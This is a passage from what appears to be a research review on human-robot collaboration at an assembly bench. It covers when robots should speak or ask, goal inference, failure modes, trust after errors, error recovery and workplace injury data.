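At the stamp, the robot could have removed the doubt by telling the person to go first. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) compared commands with statements about the robot's own state and with silent movement. In an online experiment, 151 participants watched videos and clicked buttons to carry a table out of a room with a robot. The robot's sensors could detect the exit only if it faced the door, but the instructions made the opposite direction look closer. When the partners turned the table in opposite directions, it did not move.

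The robot estimated two of the person's traits. Adaptability was the chance that the person would switch direction after the robot disagreed through its movements, and compliance was the chance that they would follow a spoken command. If both seemed low, the robot gave way, because people in pilot studies had lost trust in a robot that always insisted.

| What the robot could do | Example | Participants who switched to the better direction |
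|---|---|---|
| Move only | turn the table the other way | 60% |
| Move and make statements about itself | "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Move and give commands | "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

Commands worked significantly better than either alternative, and participants trusted the commanding robot about as much as the one that only moved. The gain from statements could have been due to chance. Some participants doubted the robot, and one wrote that "he thinks that he knows better than me". In a follow-up with 52 people, the robot dropped "I think" and 90% switched, which was not significantly more than the earlier 79%.

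Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people distrusted the statements because they could not check them. At the bench, a person can check "I can't reach leg 4" by looking at the arm. Rizwan's volunteers rated explanations of this kind 4.7 out of 5 on average, which fits this suggestion.

A command removes the need to find out what the person intends, but it helps only if the robot's plan is better than theirs. In the video task, the experimenters had made sure it was. At the bench, a robot that misread a slot might tell the person to put leg 4 where leg 3 already is. Clicking a button to change direction is also much easier than removing a half-screwed-in leg.

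### Deciding when to speak

Each utterance takes some of the person's attention, so the robot also has to decide whether to speak. *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) made speech one of the actions in a POMDP. In its kitchen task, a person made four sandwiches while a robot arm poured four cups of juice, and the two could not work at the same spot at once. The robot could ask where the person was going, announce its next action, tell the person where to make the next sandwich, or say nothing.

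The model penalises an utterance more heavily if it closely follows another:

`cost = 15^(1 − t ÷ 3)`

Here *t* is the number of seconds since the robot last spoke, capped at 3. The penalty for speaking again is about 6 points after one second, 2.5 after two and 1 after three or more. The planner weighs this penalty against the time speaking might save and the collisions it might prevent.

Fifteen people worked with each of three robots. One stayed silent. Another followed fixed rules, such as announcing each new activity and asking when every destination had a probability below 0.35. The third used the planner to decide when to speak.

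| Robot | Task reward | Time (seconds) | Utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292.2 | 95.4 | 0 |
| Spoke by fixed rules | −312.2 | 98.7 | 4.4 |
| Planned when to speak | −236.4 | 88.4 | 5.4 |

The robot that planned its speech earned a significantly better reward than the robot with fixed rules or the silent robot. The differences in time could be due to chance, and participants' ratings of the robots did not differ significantly. The robot with fixed rules spoke almost as often as the one that planned, but did no better than the silent one.

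The design of the comparison may explain part of its poor result. Its movements came from a planner that did not include speech, so it could not plan around the effect of its own words. Unhelkar and colleagues also set by hand how speech affects people, and learned the rest of their model of the person from recordings of only three people. Still, the result is a warning for HCP-ASP, whose rules have the robot ask about any suitable leg in the person's hand, even if the person has already lined it up with a slot.

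### Looking first, then asking

The earlier leg example, with the same odds, camera and rewards, shows how the robot can combine asking with looking. When the robot asks "Are you attaching that?", the person answers 90% of the time, and the robot receives the correct answer in 90% of those cases. Both values are assumptions from Unhelkar and colleagues' model. The robot waits if it hears "yes" or nothing.

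| Policy, over 100 moments | Looks | Questions | Total reward before the cost of looking and asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look twice, with independent errors | 148 | 0 | +40.8 |
| Ask every time | 0 | 100 | +10.8 |
| Look, and ask only after "not attaching" | 100 | 48 | +47.5 |

Under the last policy, the robot asks in the 48 cases where the camera returns "not attaching", and the person is attaching in 12 of them. It gets the answer "no" and moves in about 30 times, and only one of those moves is a mistake. Asking after looking is worth about 1 point, compared with 0.11 for asking without looking, because the robot no longer asks when it would wait anyway.

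Asking the person also helps when something blocks the camera and a second look would repeat the first one's mistake, because a blocked camera doesn't make the robot more likely to mishear the reply. The robot should therefore look first. If the remaining doubt affects its next action, it should then ask.

### What questions add to watching

In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) tested the same robot with and without letting it ask questions. A simulated person stated preferences such as "sweet" or "breakfast", then cooked one of 30 meals, and the robot had to work out which meal it was and help.

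Their robot measures its uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when all the goals it is considering are equally likely. It asks when the entropy, as a percentage of this maximum, exceeds a threshold for interrupting the person. The threshold jumps after each question and then falls steadily. Suppose the threshold falls from 100% to a minimum of 50% over a minute, and the robot gives slot 2 a probability of 80% and slot 3 a probability of 20%. The entropy is 72% of its maximum, so the robot asks once about 33 seconds have passed since its last question. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the entropy is 47% of its maximum and the robot never asks.

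This rule does not account for how serious a mistake would be. A 10% chance of fetching the wrong leg and a 10% chance of trapping a finger produce the same entropy, although only the second justifies an interruption. A POMDP can distinguish the two because it compares the rewards of acting with and without the answer.

In 967 simulated runs, questions improved the robot's guesses about the goal more than its actions:

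| What the robot used | Robot's mistakes per meal | How often its best guess was right |
|---|---|---|
| The person's actions | 11.75 | 50% |
| Actions and stated preferences | 4.90 | 58% |
| Actions, preferences and questions | 4.10 | 75% |

The robot asked about two questions per meal. In another version, it had a list of all 30 recipes and many possible orders of steps for each. Questions then raised the accuracy of its best guess at the meal from 68% to 95%, but mistakes fell only from 0.12 per meal to none. The robot was already doing almost everything right without knowing which meal the person was making, because many meals share the same steps. A factory also has a list of its products and their assembly orders, so many of the robot's questions about which product the worker is building would not change what it does next.

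The exception is a step where the worker has a real choice. In the toy-car study by Yu and colleagues, combining vision and speech at such a step worked better than using either alone. Of the evidence so far, this is the closest to work at an assembly table.

#### When people prefer a robot that doesn't wait to be asked

People may not want to ask for help either. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026) had 18 people build a tower of coloured bricks from memory, with some of the bricks out of reach. Each person worked under three conditions: alone, with a small mobile robot that helped only on request, and with one that fetched bricks and pointed out errors unprompted.

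Participants took about equally long whether the robot helped unprompted or only when asked. They were fastest alone, probably because they had to wait for the robot when it helped. Even so, 67% preferred the robot that helped unprompted, 28% preferred to ask, and one person preferred to work alone. Those who preferred to ask wanted more control. According to Arreghini and colleagues, an earlier study by Baraglia and colleagues found that people worked best with a robot that took the initiative, but most wanted to decide when it helped.

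A hidden operator controlled the robot in the tower study, so the robot perceived the work as well as a person could. Even so, its unprompted help did not save time. A robot that relied on one of the recognition programs described earlier would sometimes bring the wrong brick, and people might then like it less.

#### Confirming before acting

*Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026) studied what a robot should do after a person gives it an instruction. The robot either confirmed its understanding aloud or acted without confirming, and its understanding was either right or wrong. The 32 participants did one task in which errors had minor consequences and one in which the consequences were serious.

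Participants reported the least effort when the robot understood correctly and acted without speaking. When it silently acted on a misunderstanding, they had to notice and repair the error themselves. In the high-stakes task, they valued the confirmation despite the extra effort. These results concern perceived effort, not accidents avoided. They suggest that the robot should confirm before it brings the foot with the nail near someone's hand, but fetch leg 2 without comment.

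Earlier research that Zhang and colleagues review found that people become frustrated when a robot confirms what it has already understood, and that they expect fewer confirmations as they get used to the robot. A fixed verbosity setting, like the one in Rizwan's thesis, would not reduce confirmations over time. *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) notes that researchers had not yet studied how the form and frequency of two-way communication affect teamwork.

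### Missing replies and broken promises

The robot that Mangin and colleagues built treated silence as a sign of agreement, which was reasonable because the person had an error button. In a noisy workshop, however, the person may not have heard the question, so a robot should not infer anything from their silence. A lamp or screen could repeat the question.

Simulations often leave out the possibility that the person won't answer the robot's questions. In *PACT* (2026), a robot decides when to ask about a person's intention and when to ask what help they need, and the simulated person always replies. This can test whether the robot picks good moments to ask, but not how well it works when the person doesn't reply.

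A person may also say "yes" and then do something else. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a study in which people and a robot assembled a toy car and negotiated who would do each step. The instructions required participants to finish any step they accepted, so the study could not measure how often people break such a promise. A robot that treats "yes" as strong evidence and then checks the slot can recover from a broken promise, but HCP-ASP cannot.

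Answers also go out of date, especially answers about what the person is doing now. In the leg example, a look and a "no" leave a 4% chance that the person is attaching. If a person holding a leg has a 0.2 probability of starting to attach it in the next moment, that chance rises to 23%, above the one-in-six limit for moving in. A question and its answer take several seconds, so the answer to "Are you attaching that?" may be out of date before the person has finished giving it. The answer to "Will you attach leg 3 next?" stays useful for longer, and a camera cannot supply it.

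Sometimes telling is better than asking. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (2022) describes a planner that predicts when the partners' beliefs will diverge and communicates to correct the difference where needed. If the person had not noticed the robot filling a slot, the robot could tell them it is full before they bring another leg there. The person doesn't need to reply, though the robot still can't be sure that they heard.

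### Letting the person's next move answer the question

A robot can sometimes learn a person's goal without speaking, by acting in ways that lead the person to reveal it. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* presents a method that looks for critical decision points, where people with different goals would do different things next. The robot does the steps that many possible goals share, which leaves the person with the steps that differ. For example, if the person might be making a salad or a stew, the robot fetches ingredients that both need. The person then shows which dish they are making by adding the kale to either the bowl or the pan.

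The insect-hotel robot could do the same by bringing all the shared parts first. The worker would then have to reach for a part that fits only one type, if any were in stock.

In simulations of 30 recipes, meals took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake. The method added 0.7 steps, compared with 11.0 for a robot that inferred the goal without trying to influence the person. A robot using the method usually made its last wrong guess around the middle of the meal. The question-asking robot, in the version with known recipes and step orders, made its last wrong guess within the first tenth. The silent robot took longer to identify the goal, but it did useful work in the meantime and did not interrupt anyone.

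The method assumes that the partners take turns, that the person never changes goal, and that in the kitchen the robot sees every step. In the two demonstrations with a real robot, a researcher played the partner and described each action aloud, so the evidence for silent coordination relied on speech in place of action recognition, which often fails in assembly.

A robot also cannot settle every conflict by movement alone. In the table-carrying experiment, 40% of participants did not adapt to a robot that only moved. Moving towards an object to signal an intention is a poor choice if the person may be reaching for it too, as some of Rizwan's volunteers did with the stamp.

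### Separating the warning, the question and the look

Rizwan's comparison switched off every kind of speech at once. A better trial would test warnings separately. It would split newcomers into three groups, because people cannot forget a warning once they have heard it. One group would get no warning, one would see a printed label on the foot, and one would hear the robot's warning before work began. A blunt copy would replace the nail. If a warning cut the share of people who reach for the foot from 60% to 10%, about 15 people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Distinguishing a label that cut the share to 20% from a spoken warning that cut it to 10% would take about 200 per group.

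A second experiment would compare questions with watching. Every participant would see the label, and a lamp beside leg 4 would light up whenever the robot needed help with it, so even a silent robot could get the table finished. There would be four versions of the robot:

| | Does not ask | Asks about intentions |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not use the camera** | follows a fixed order | relies on the person's answers |
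| **Uses the camera** | relies on what it sees | looks first, then asks if the answer would change its action |

Each participant would work with all four in varied order, half of them with recorded workshop noise. The team would measure idle time, how often both partners reached for the same object, and how often the robot chose the wrong part or slot. It would also count unanswered questions, misheard replies and promises that people broke. Participants would rate their effort after each session.

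The results should be reported separately for steps with only one sensible next move and steps with several. On present evidence, the robot's questions will probably add a good deal when there are several sensible moves and little when there is only one. If workshop noise cancels that benefit, the robot should ask through a screen or button instead of a loudspeaker.

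## Failures that remain in the shared workspace

Even with a good planner, a working camera and certified limits on the arm, a robot at the bench can delay the assembly, spoil the work on the table or hurt the person. A wrong estimate of what the person is doing causes harm only through what the robot does before a new observation or a spoken answer corrects it, or a physical limit stops the motion.

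### Six mistakes at the bench

The table follows six mistakes through the assembly example. Nobody has tested the four approaches on the same cases, so the entries are inferences from how each approach works.

| Mistake | Likely result | Conditional plan | Probabilities over what the person is doing | Adaptive planner | Physical safety limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot judges a full hand empty | delay, sometimes a collision | misses it until the next look at the hand | catches it if a second look is independent | catches it late, once the leg is in place | stop the arm or soften the contact |
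| The robot identifies the part but records the wrong slot | delay or a bad product | misses it | catches it when the gripper meets the leg | catches it only if the robot checks the slot again | only limit how hard the robot pushes |
| The person changes their mind after the robot looked | delay, sometimes a collision | catches it at the next look or question | catches it if the robot looks again in time | catches it once the camera detects the change | stop the arm or soften the contact |
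| Both reach for the same part | delay, sometimes injury | prevents it if the robot speaks first | can prevent it if the model includes speech | catches it once the camera detects the reach | stop the arm or soften the contact |
| The robot releases a part the person does not yet hold | damaged part or injury | misses it | makes it rarer by requiring more evidence | responds only after the part has fallen | do not prevent it |
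| The person holds two parts or leaves the camera's view | delay, sometimes a bad product | has no branch for it | catches it only if the designer checks for observations that fit nothing | drops the failed action and chooses another | still protect the person if a scanner covers the area |

If the robot misreads a full hand as empty, it usually causes only a delay, because most people will see the arm coming and wait or pick another slot. If the robot asks for help with leg 4 instead, the person will probably say no because they are busy, and the robot can ask again. The mistake is more dangerous if the person is bent over the table and does not see the arm.

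The table can still be assembled correctly after the robot records a wrong slot. In the earlier example, the robot records leg 3 in slot 2 when it is really in slot 3. If the robot then happens to bring leg 2 to slot 4, the person will put leg 4 into slot 2, the only one still empty. The robot's check can return only slot 3, the one still free on its record, so the robot correctly counts the table as finished. The error is harmless here because the legs are interchangeable. If each slot needed a different part, the same misreading could produce a bad product.

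If the person changes their mind while the arm is moving, the robot may not detect the change before the arm arrives. An arm moving at 250 mm/s takes two seconds to cover half a metre. If every detection took 1.2 seconds, the median delay of Ziaeetabar's live program, and the person was equally likely to switch at any point during the movement, the robot would detect at most 40% of the switches before the arm arrived.

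When both partners reach for the stamp, the robot may have perceived the scene correctly, because the stamp was free and the person's hand was empty when the robot looked. An agreement about who goes first would prevent this, as in Rizwan's sessions with speech, but a better camera would not.

These collisions are most dangerous while the robot is carrying the foot with the nail. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments in which the German Aerospace Center tested collisions with sharp tools such as screwdrivers, knives and needles on lamb tissue and artificial skin. When the robot had no collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue.

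#### Letting go too early

Releasing a part too early is the one mistake in the table that the usual safety limits do not address. Suppose the robot is passing the table top to the person. The camera program returns "holding" because the person's fingers are touching the edge, and the gripper opens. The arm is still and touches nobody, so it breaks no limit on speed, distance or force, but the top can fall on the person's hands or feet. In Nguyen and Cosgun's test, the program reported a grasp in about one in six of the frames without one, so a robot that let go after a single reading would drop a lot of parts.

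A force sensor in the robot's wrist offers a more direct check. A 3 kg table top pulls on the gripper with about 29 newtons, and the robot could wait until nearly all of that load has been gone for half a second. Something else is then supporting the top, and the robot can let go whether that is the person or the bench. The robot does not need to recognise a grip, but this check cannot prevent a person from taking the weight and then losing hold.

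#### Outside the model

If the person picks up legs 3 and 4 together, HCP-ASP's robot may record only one of them and reach for the other. Riedelbauch's adaptive robot could make the same mistake but would then choose another job.

A worse error can occur when the person leaves the camera's view, depending on how the recognition program treats an image with no hands in it. If the person crouches to pick up a dropped screw, the program may return "not holding" even though it cannot see their hands. It should return "unknown", but HCP-ASP's yes-or-no check for holding does not allow that answer. A safety scanner can still detect the crouching person if it covers that part of the floor.

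### What it costs not to know

*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much a robot's performance suffers when it lacks information about the person. It compared two scripted robots in simulation on 37 tasks, such as stacking bowls, emptying a bin or taking an object from a person. Both robots had the exact position of every object and used the same program to move the arm. Only one also received the person's position, the start and end of each human action, and the correct goal given that action. Any contact with the animated human figure counted as a failure.

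The informed robot succeeded in 99% of attempts and never hit the person. The uninformed robot succeeded in 48% and hit the person in 30%. The table breaks down the success rates and adds π0, the best of four learned policies. π0 is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements.

| What the person does | Informed robot | Uninformed robot | π0 |
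|---|---|---|---|
| Shows by their actions what the robot should do | 99% | 38% | 16% |
| Does part of the robot's job | 99% | 54% | 16% |
| Temporarily takes or blocks an object | 100% | 0% | 9% |
| Does unrelated work nearby | 98% | 97% | 31% |

The uninformed robot succeeded in 97% of attempts when the person was working nearby on something else. Hardly any of its collisions can have happened in those attempts, so it must have hit the person in about 40% of attempts in the other three groups. The collisions happened mostly when the robot and the person worked on the same objects, as they do at the assembly bench.

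The gap between the two scripted robots is an upper limit on what better sensing could achieve, because the informed robot received the right goal as well as the facts. A robot that watches and infers would probably perform somewhere between the two. On a real bench, a protective stop would turn many of the collisions into delays.

Between 60% and 66% of the learned policies' failures involved handling objects badly or not recovering after the person had changed something, and another 22% to 27% were collisions. Explicit misunderstandings, such as choosing the wrong object, were much less common. Zhou and colleagues point out that the largest group includes errors that the person's actions set off, so it does not measure clumsiness alone. π0 succeeded more often overall than a simpler policy called ACT (19% of attempts versus 10%), but it also hit the person more often (21% versus 10%).

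When ACT worked alone on a real arm, it emptied a bin in 40% of 30 trials. When a person did part of the job, it succeeded in 13% of trials, or 33% after training on simulated examples of such help. When a person picked up or blocked an object, it failed every time, even after training on simulated interruptions.

### Acting too early, out of step or on the old plan

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HRIBench*, looked more closely at how such policies fail with people. They sorted 13 simulated tasks by the person's role. An instructor shows the robot what to do by gesture or demonstration, a collaborator hands over an object or moves one with the robot, and an intruder interferes with its work. Language models wrote the scenarios, and another program generated the human movements. Of 2,000 generated interactions, 786 passed automatic and manual checks.

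Liu and colleagues trained two vision-language-action models, GR00T N1.5 and π0.5, and a third policy, ACT, on 50 examples of each task and tested them on ten new ones.

| The person's role | GR00T N1.5 | π0.5 | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 53% | 53% | 43% |
| Collaborator | 50% | 46% | 37% |
| Intruder | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With instructors, the policies often picked the wrong target or started before the person had finished the signal. At the bench, a robot might reach for leg 1 while the person's finger is still moving towards leg 2. Waiting a moment longer would let the robot see the correct target.

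When working with people, the robots often had the right goal but still failed because they moved too early or too late, or fell out of sync with the person while handling a shared object. For example, a robot can let go of a table top too soon. To prevent this, the robot needs to know how far the person has got as well as what they intend to do.

When a person intruded, the policies often carried on with the original plan after the person had made it useless. All three got a perfect score for doing the steps in the prescribed order but failed 90% of the tasks. DECAF and E-UHTP should be less prone to this failure, provided the camera detects the person's intervention.

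The rates in the table are consistent with three instructor tasks, seven collaborator tasks and three intruder tasks, so each 10% rate represents three successes in 30 runs. The true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 27%, but even 27% is far below what a factory would accept. The simulated intruders also followed a fixed schedule whatever the robot did, whereas a real person would often pull back a hand or shout.

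Liu and colleagues also trained GR00T N1.5 to control a small real arm, using 20 recorded demonstrations for each of three tasks. The model succeeded in 3 of 30 trials. After additional training on simulated interactions, it succeeded in 13 of 30, including 4 of 10 in the task where someone interfered. In the bin experiment by Zhou and colleagues, training on simulated interruptions alone produced no successes on the real arm. The tasks and policies differ, but the results suggest that simulation helps most when the robot also learns from some real examples.

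### When the robot keeps making mistakes

A person who has seen the robot fail may treat it differently afterwards. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, studied this with 54 people who each solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot. The robot placed four pieces of each puzzle, and the person placed three. In the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, the robot failed on purpose in one of three ways:

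- It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece.
- It put a triangle in the slot meant for a parallelogram.
- It failed to close its gripper and then moved as if it were carrying the piece.

The robot also responded to mistakes in different ways. Sometimes it carried on without comment. Sometimes it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to fix it. In other cases it named the mistake, apologised and corrected the wrong placement or missed grasp itself.

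Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure, and later failures changed it much less. For the wrong slot and the missed grasp, participants trusted the robot significantly more if it acknowledged the mistake, and the vague apology raised trust nearly as much as the full explanation. When the robot froze, its response made no significant difference to trust. Some participants thought the robot had paused to process.

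Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and the others saw three different ones. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who saw different failures rated the robot as less intelligent after the second one, but the difference had disappeared by the third. Only six people saw each repeated failure, so the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

When the robot ignored its mistakes, one participant commented that they felt "very lost and unsure whether to help or not". Another, after the robot filled the wrong slot, said that it "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". The planners do not model the risk that a robot acting on a false record will lead the person to doubt a correct view of the table, even though that person is often the only one who could have corrected the robot.

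Some participants liked solving the problem together when the robot asked for help, while others thought it was handing them its own job. The result is still useful for robots with a limited ability to diagnose their own failures. A monitor like the one Çoruhlu and colleagues propose may detect that the table differs from the plan long before it can identify the cause, and the robot can tell the person at that point.

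The study involved no danger. Participants had to wait for the robot's signal before placing a piece, so nobody reached for the same part at the same time. The experimenters scripted both the failures and the responses, so the robot did not detect its own failures. Tabatabaei and colleagues collected ratings and comments but did not measure how quickly people noticed and repaired the errors, which would matter more in a factory.

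### Letting the person correct the robot

In HCP-ASP, a wrongly recorded attachment stays on record for the rest of the assembly. A person could fix the error if the robot could explain its record and accept corrections. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built such a system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments.

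The exchange begins when the user asks why the robot cannot do something. A language model then searches the robot's own data in a fixed order:

1. It checks whether the robot's database includes the object.
2. It checks whether the robot can in fact carry out the action now.
3. It checks whether the robot has located the object in the present scene.
4. It looks for an unmet condition, such as a microwave door that the robot has on record as closed.

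The robot reports the first mismatch that explains the problem. If the user replies that the microwave is open, the system updates its record and the blocked action becomes available. If the robot has not located an object, it may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, it adds the object based on the user's report and asks the user to steer the arm towards it.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, with three runs each. Its explanations were correct in every case where an object could not be located and in 79% of cases where a condition was not met. Many of the errors came from odd names in the database, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its IKEA product name. Adding a short dictionary of these names raised the 79% to 92%. The system's recovery suggestions were correct 78% of the time. A vision-language model given the same images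 but not the robot's data did considerably worse throughout, so the robot needs its own data to explain its failures.

At the bench, the person might ask, "Why don't you put a leg in slot 2?" The robot would answer that leg 3 is there, the person would reply that it is in slot 3, and the robot would correct its record. But the system does not yet handle several objects of the same type, such as the drawers of one kitchen counter, and the table has four similar legs and four similar slots. The person also has to notice the error and have time to ask about it. Besch and colleagues have not yet run a user study, so there is no evidence on how often people would notice or have time to ask.

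The person can also be mistaken, so before changing the record, the robot could look at the slot again from another angle, or gently test it with the gripper once the person's hand is out of the way.

#### How much a second chance is worth

*Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) argues that designers focus too much on getting a robot's individual decisions right and too little on recovery. In its illustration, a robot fails at a task 5% of the time and fails to recover from 5% of those failures, so only 0.25% of attempts end in failure. Its main example is sorting radioactive waste in a sealed box, where clouded windows and unknown contents make some errors inevitable.

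The calculation assumes that recovery failures are independent of the original error. If a blocked camera instead repeats its mistake in half of the cases, and recovery otherwise fails 5% of the time, the final failure rate is 2.6%, about ten times the figure in the illustration. Recovery therefore helps most when it uses different evidence, such as a force sensor or the person's own view of the table.

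Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin also warn that people start to ignore a robot that reports too many errors or false alarms. They recommend that people also report errors to the robot, because people are good at spotting mistakes. Their paper proposes a design but does not test it. Recovery can fix a misplaced leg or a wrong record, but it cannot undo an injury.

### What the injury records contain

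Official records do not yet show how often misread actions cause injuries. The most detailed study is *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), whose team included the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). It found 1,076 claims, of which 85% required only medical care or at most a week off work. Contact with objects and equipment caused 58% of the injuries, and overexertion and falls caused another 31%. Many of the overexertion cases came from lifting or loading parts rather than from the robot's actions.

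Suresh and colleagues classed 76% of the claims as collaborative based on the kind of work, such as assembly, welding or material handling, and not the model of robot. Cobots made up only about a tenth of the industrial robots that factories installed in 2023, so they can hardly account for three quarters of the injuries over the two preceding decades. Claims fell by about half over the period, but Suresh and colleagues could not calculate whether the risk for each worker also fell because they lacked reliable figures for the number of workers.

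More serious injuries appear in reports to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in the reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54, and the most common injuries were finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Sanders and colleagues recommend collision-avoidance systems that detect individual limbs. At the bench, such a system would detect a hand that a scanner at ankle height misses. They also recommend more structured and detailed accident reports.

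According to OSHA, many robot accidents occur during programming, maintenance, testing, setup or adjustment, when a worker is temporarily within the robot's reach. These accidents happen outside shared work. An engineer who enters a robot's fenced area to repair it faces a different hazard from someone attaching a table leg beside a moving arm.

German accident insurers count accidents involving industrial robots that lead to at least three days off work. *Improvements in robot application safety*, from the cobot maker Universal Robots, presents these figures for 2013 to 2020. Days off work measure how serious an accident was, but not what the robot had detected beforehand.

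Neither US study lists a misread human action among its main findings, but this is weak evidence about how often misreadings happen, because each Ohio claim describes the incident in only one to three sentences. In one, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over the worker's hand. It is unclear from the claim whether the vehicle's sensors had detected the hand. The description would be the same if the vehicle had misread the worker's action, had a broken sensor or had no sensor for detecting a hand.

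Claims Journal (2019) quoted NIOSH's complaint that injury data have no standard codes for robots, which makes incidents hard to count. In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, NIOSH also argues that a standard classification would help to find and monitor cases. Such codes would identify robot injuries, but investigators would need more detail to trace one to the robot's wrong belief about the person.

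| What to record | What it would help to establish | Available in the Ohio claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the robot | whether it was a cobot | no, but Suresh and colleagues suggest adding it |
| Work in progress, such as assembly or repair | whether person and robot were sharing a task | only if the short description mentions it |
| Fence and power | whether the arm could reach the person and move | undetermined in 55% of claims for the fence and 33% for power |
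| The robot's last reading or belief about the person, with its time | what the robot was acting on, and how old the information was | no |
| What the person was actually doing, from video or interviews | whether that information was wrong | only if the short description mentions it |
| The robot's command, speed and any protective stop | whether the planner or the safety layer failed | no |

Injury claims alone would also be too rare to be much use. Ohio had about 54 robot-related claims a year across all types of robot, and there is no claim when a robot misreads a hand and makes a protective stop. Companies could instead log the same details for every protective stop. At one stop an hour, a single bench would produce about 2,000 records in a working year. The European Commission could ask for these logs when it adds logging requirements to the Machinery Regulation.
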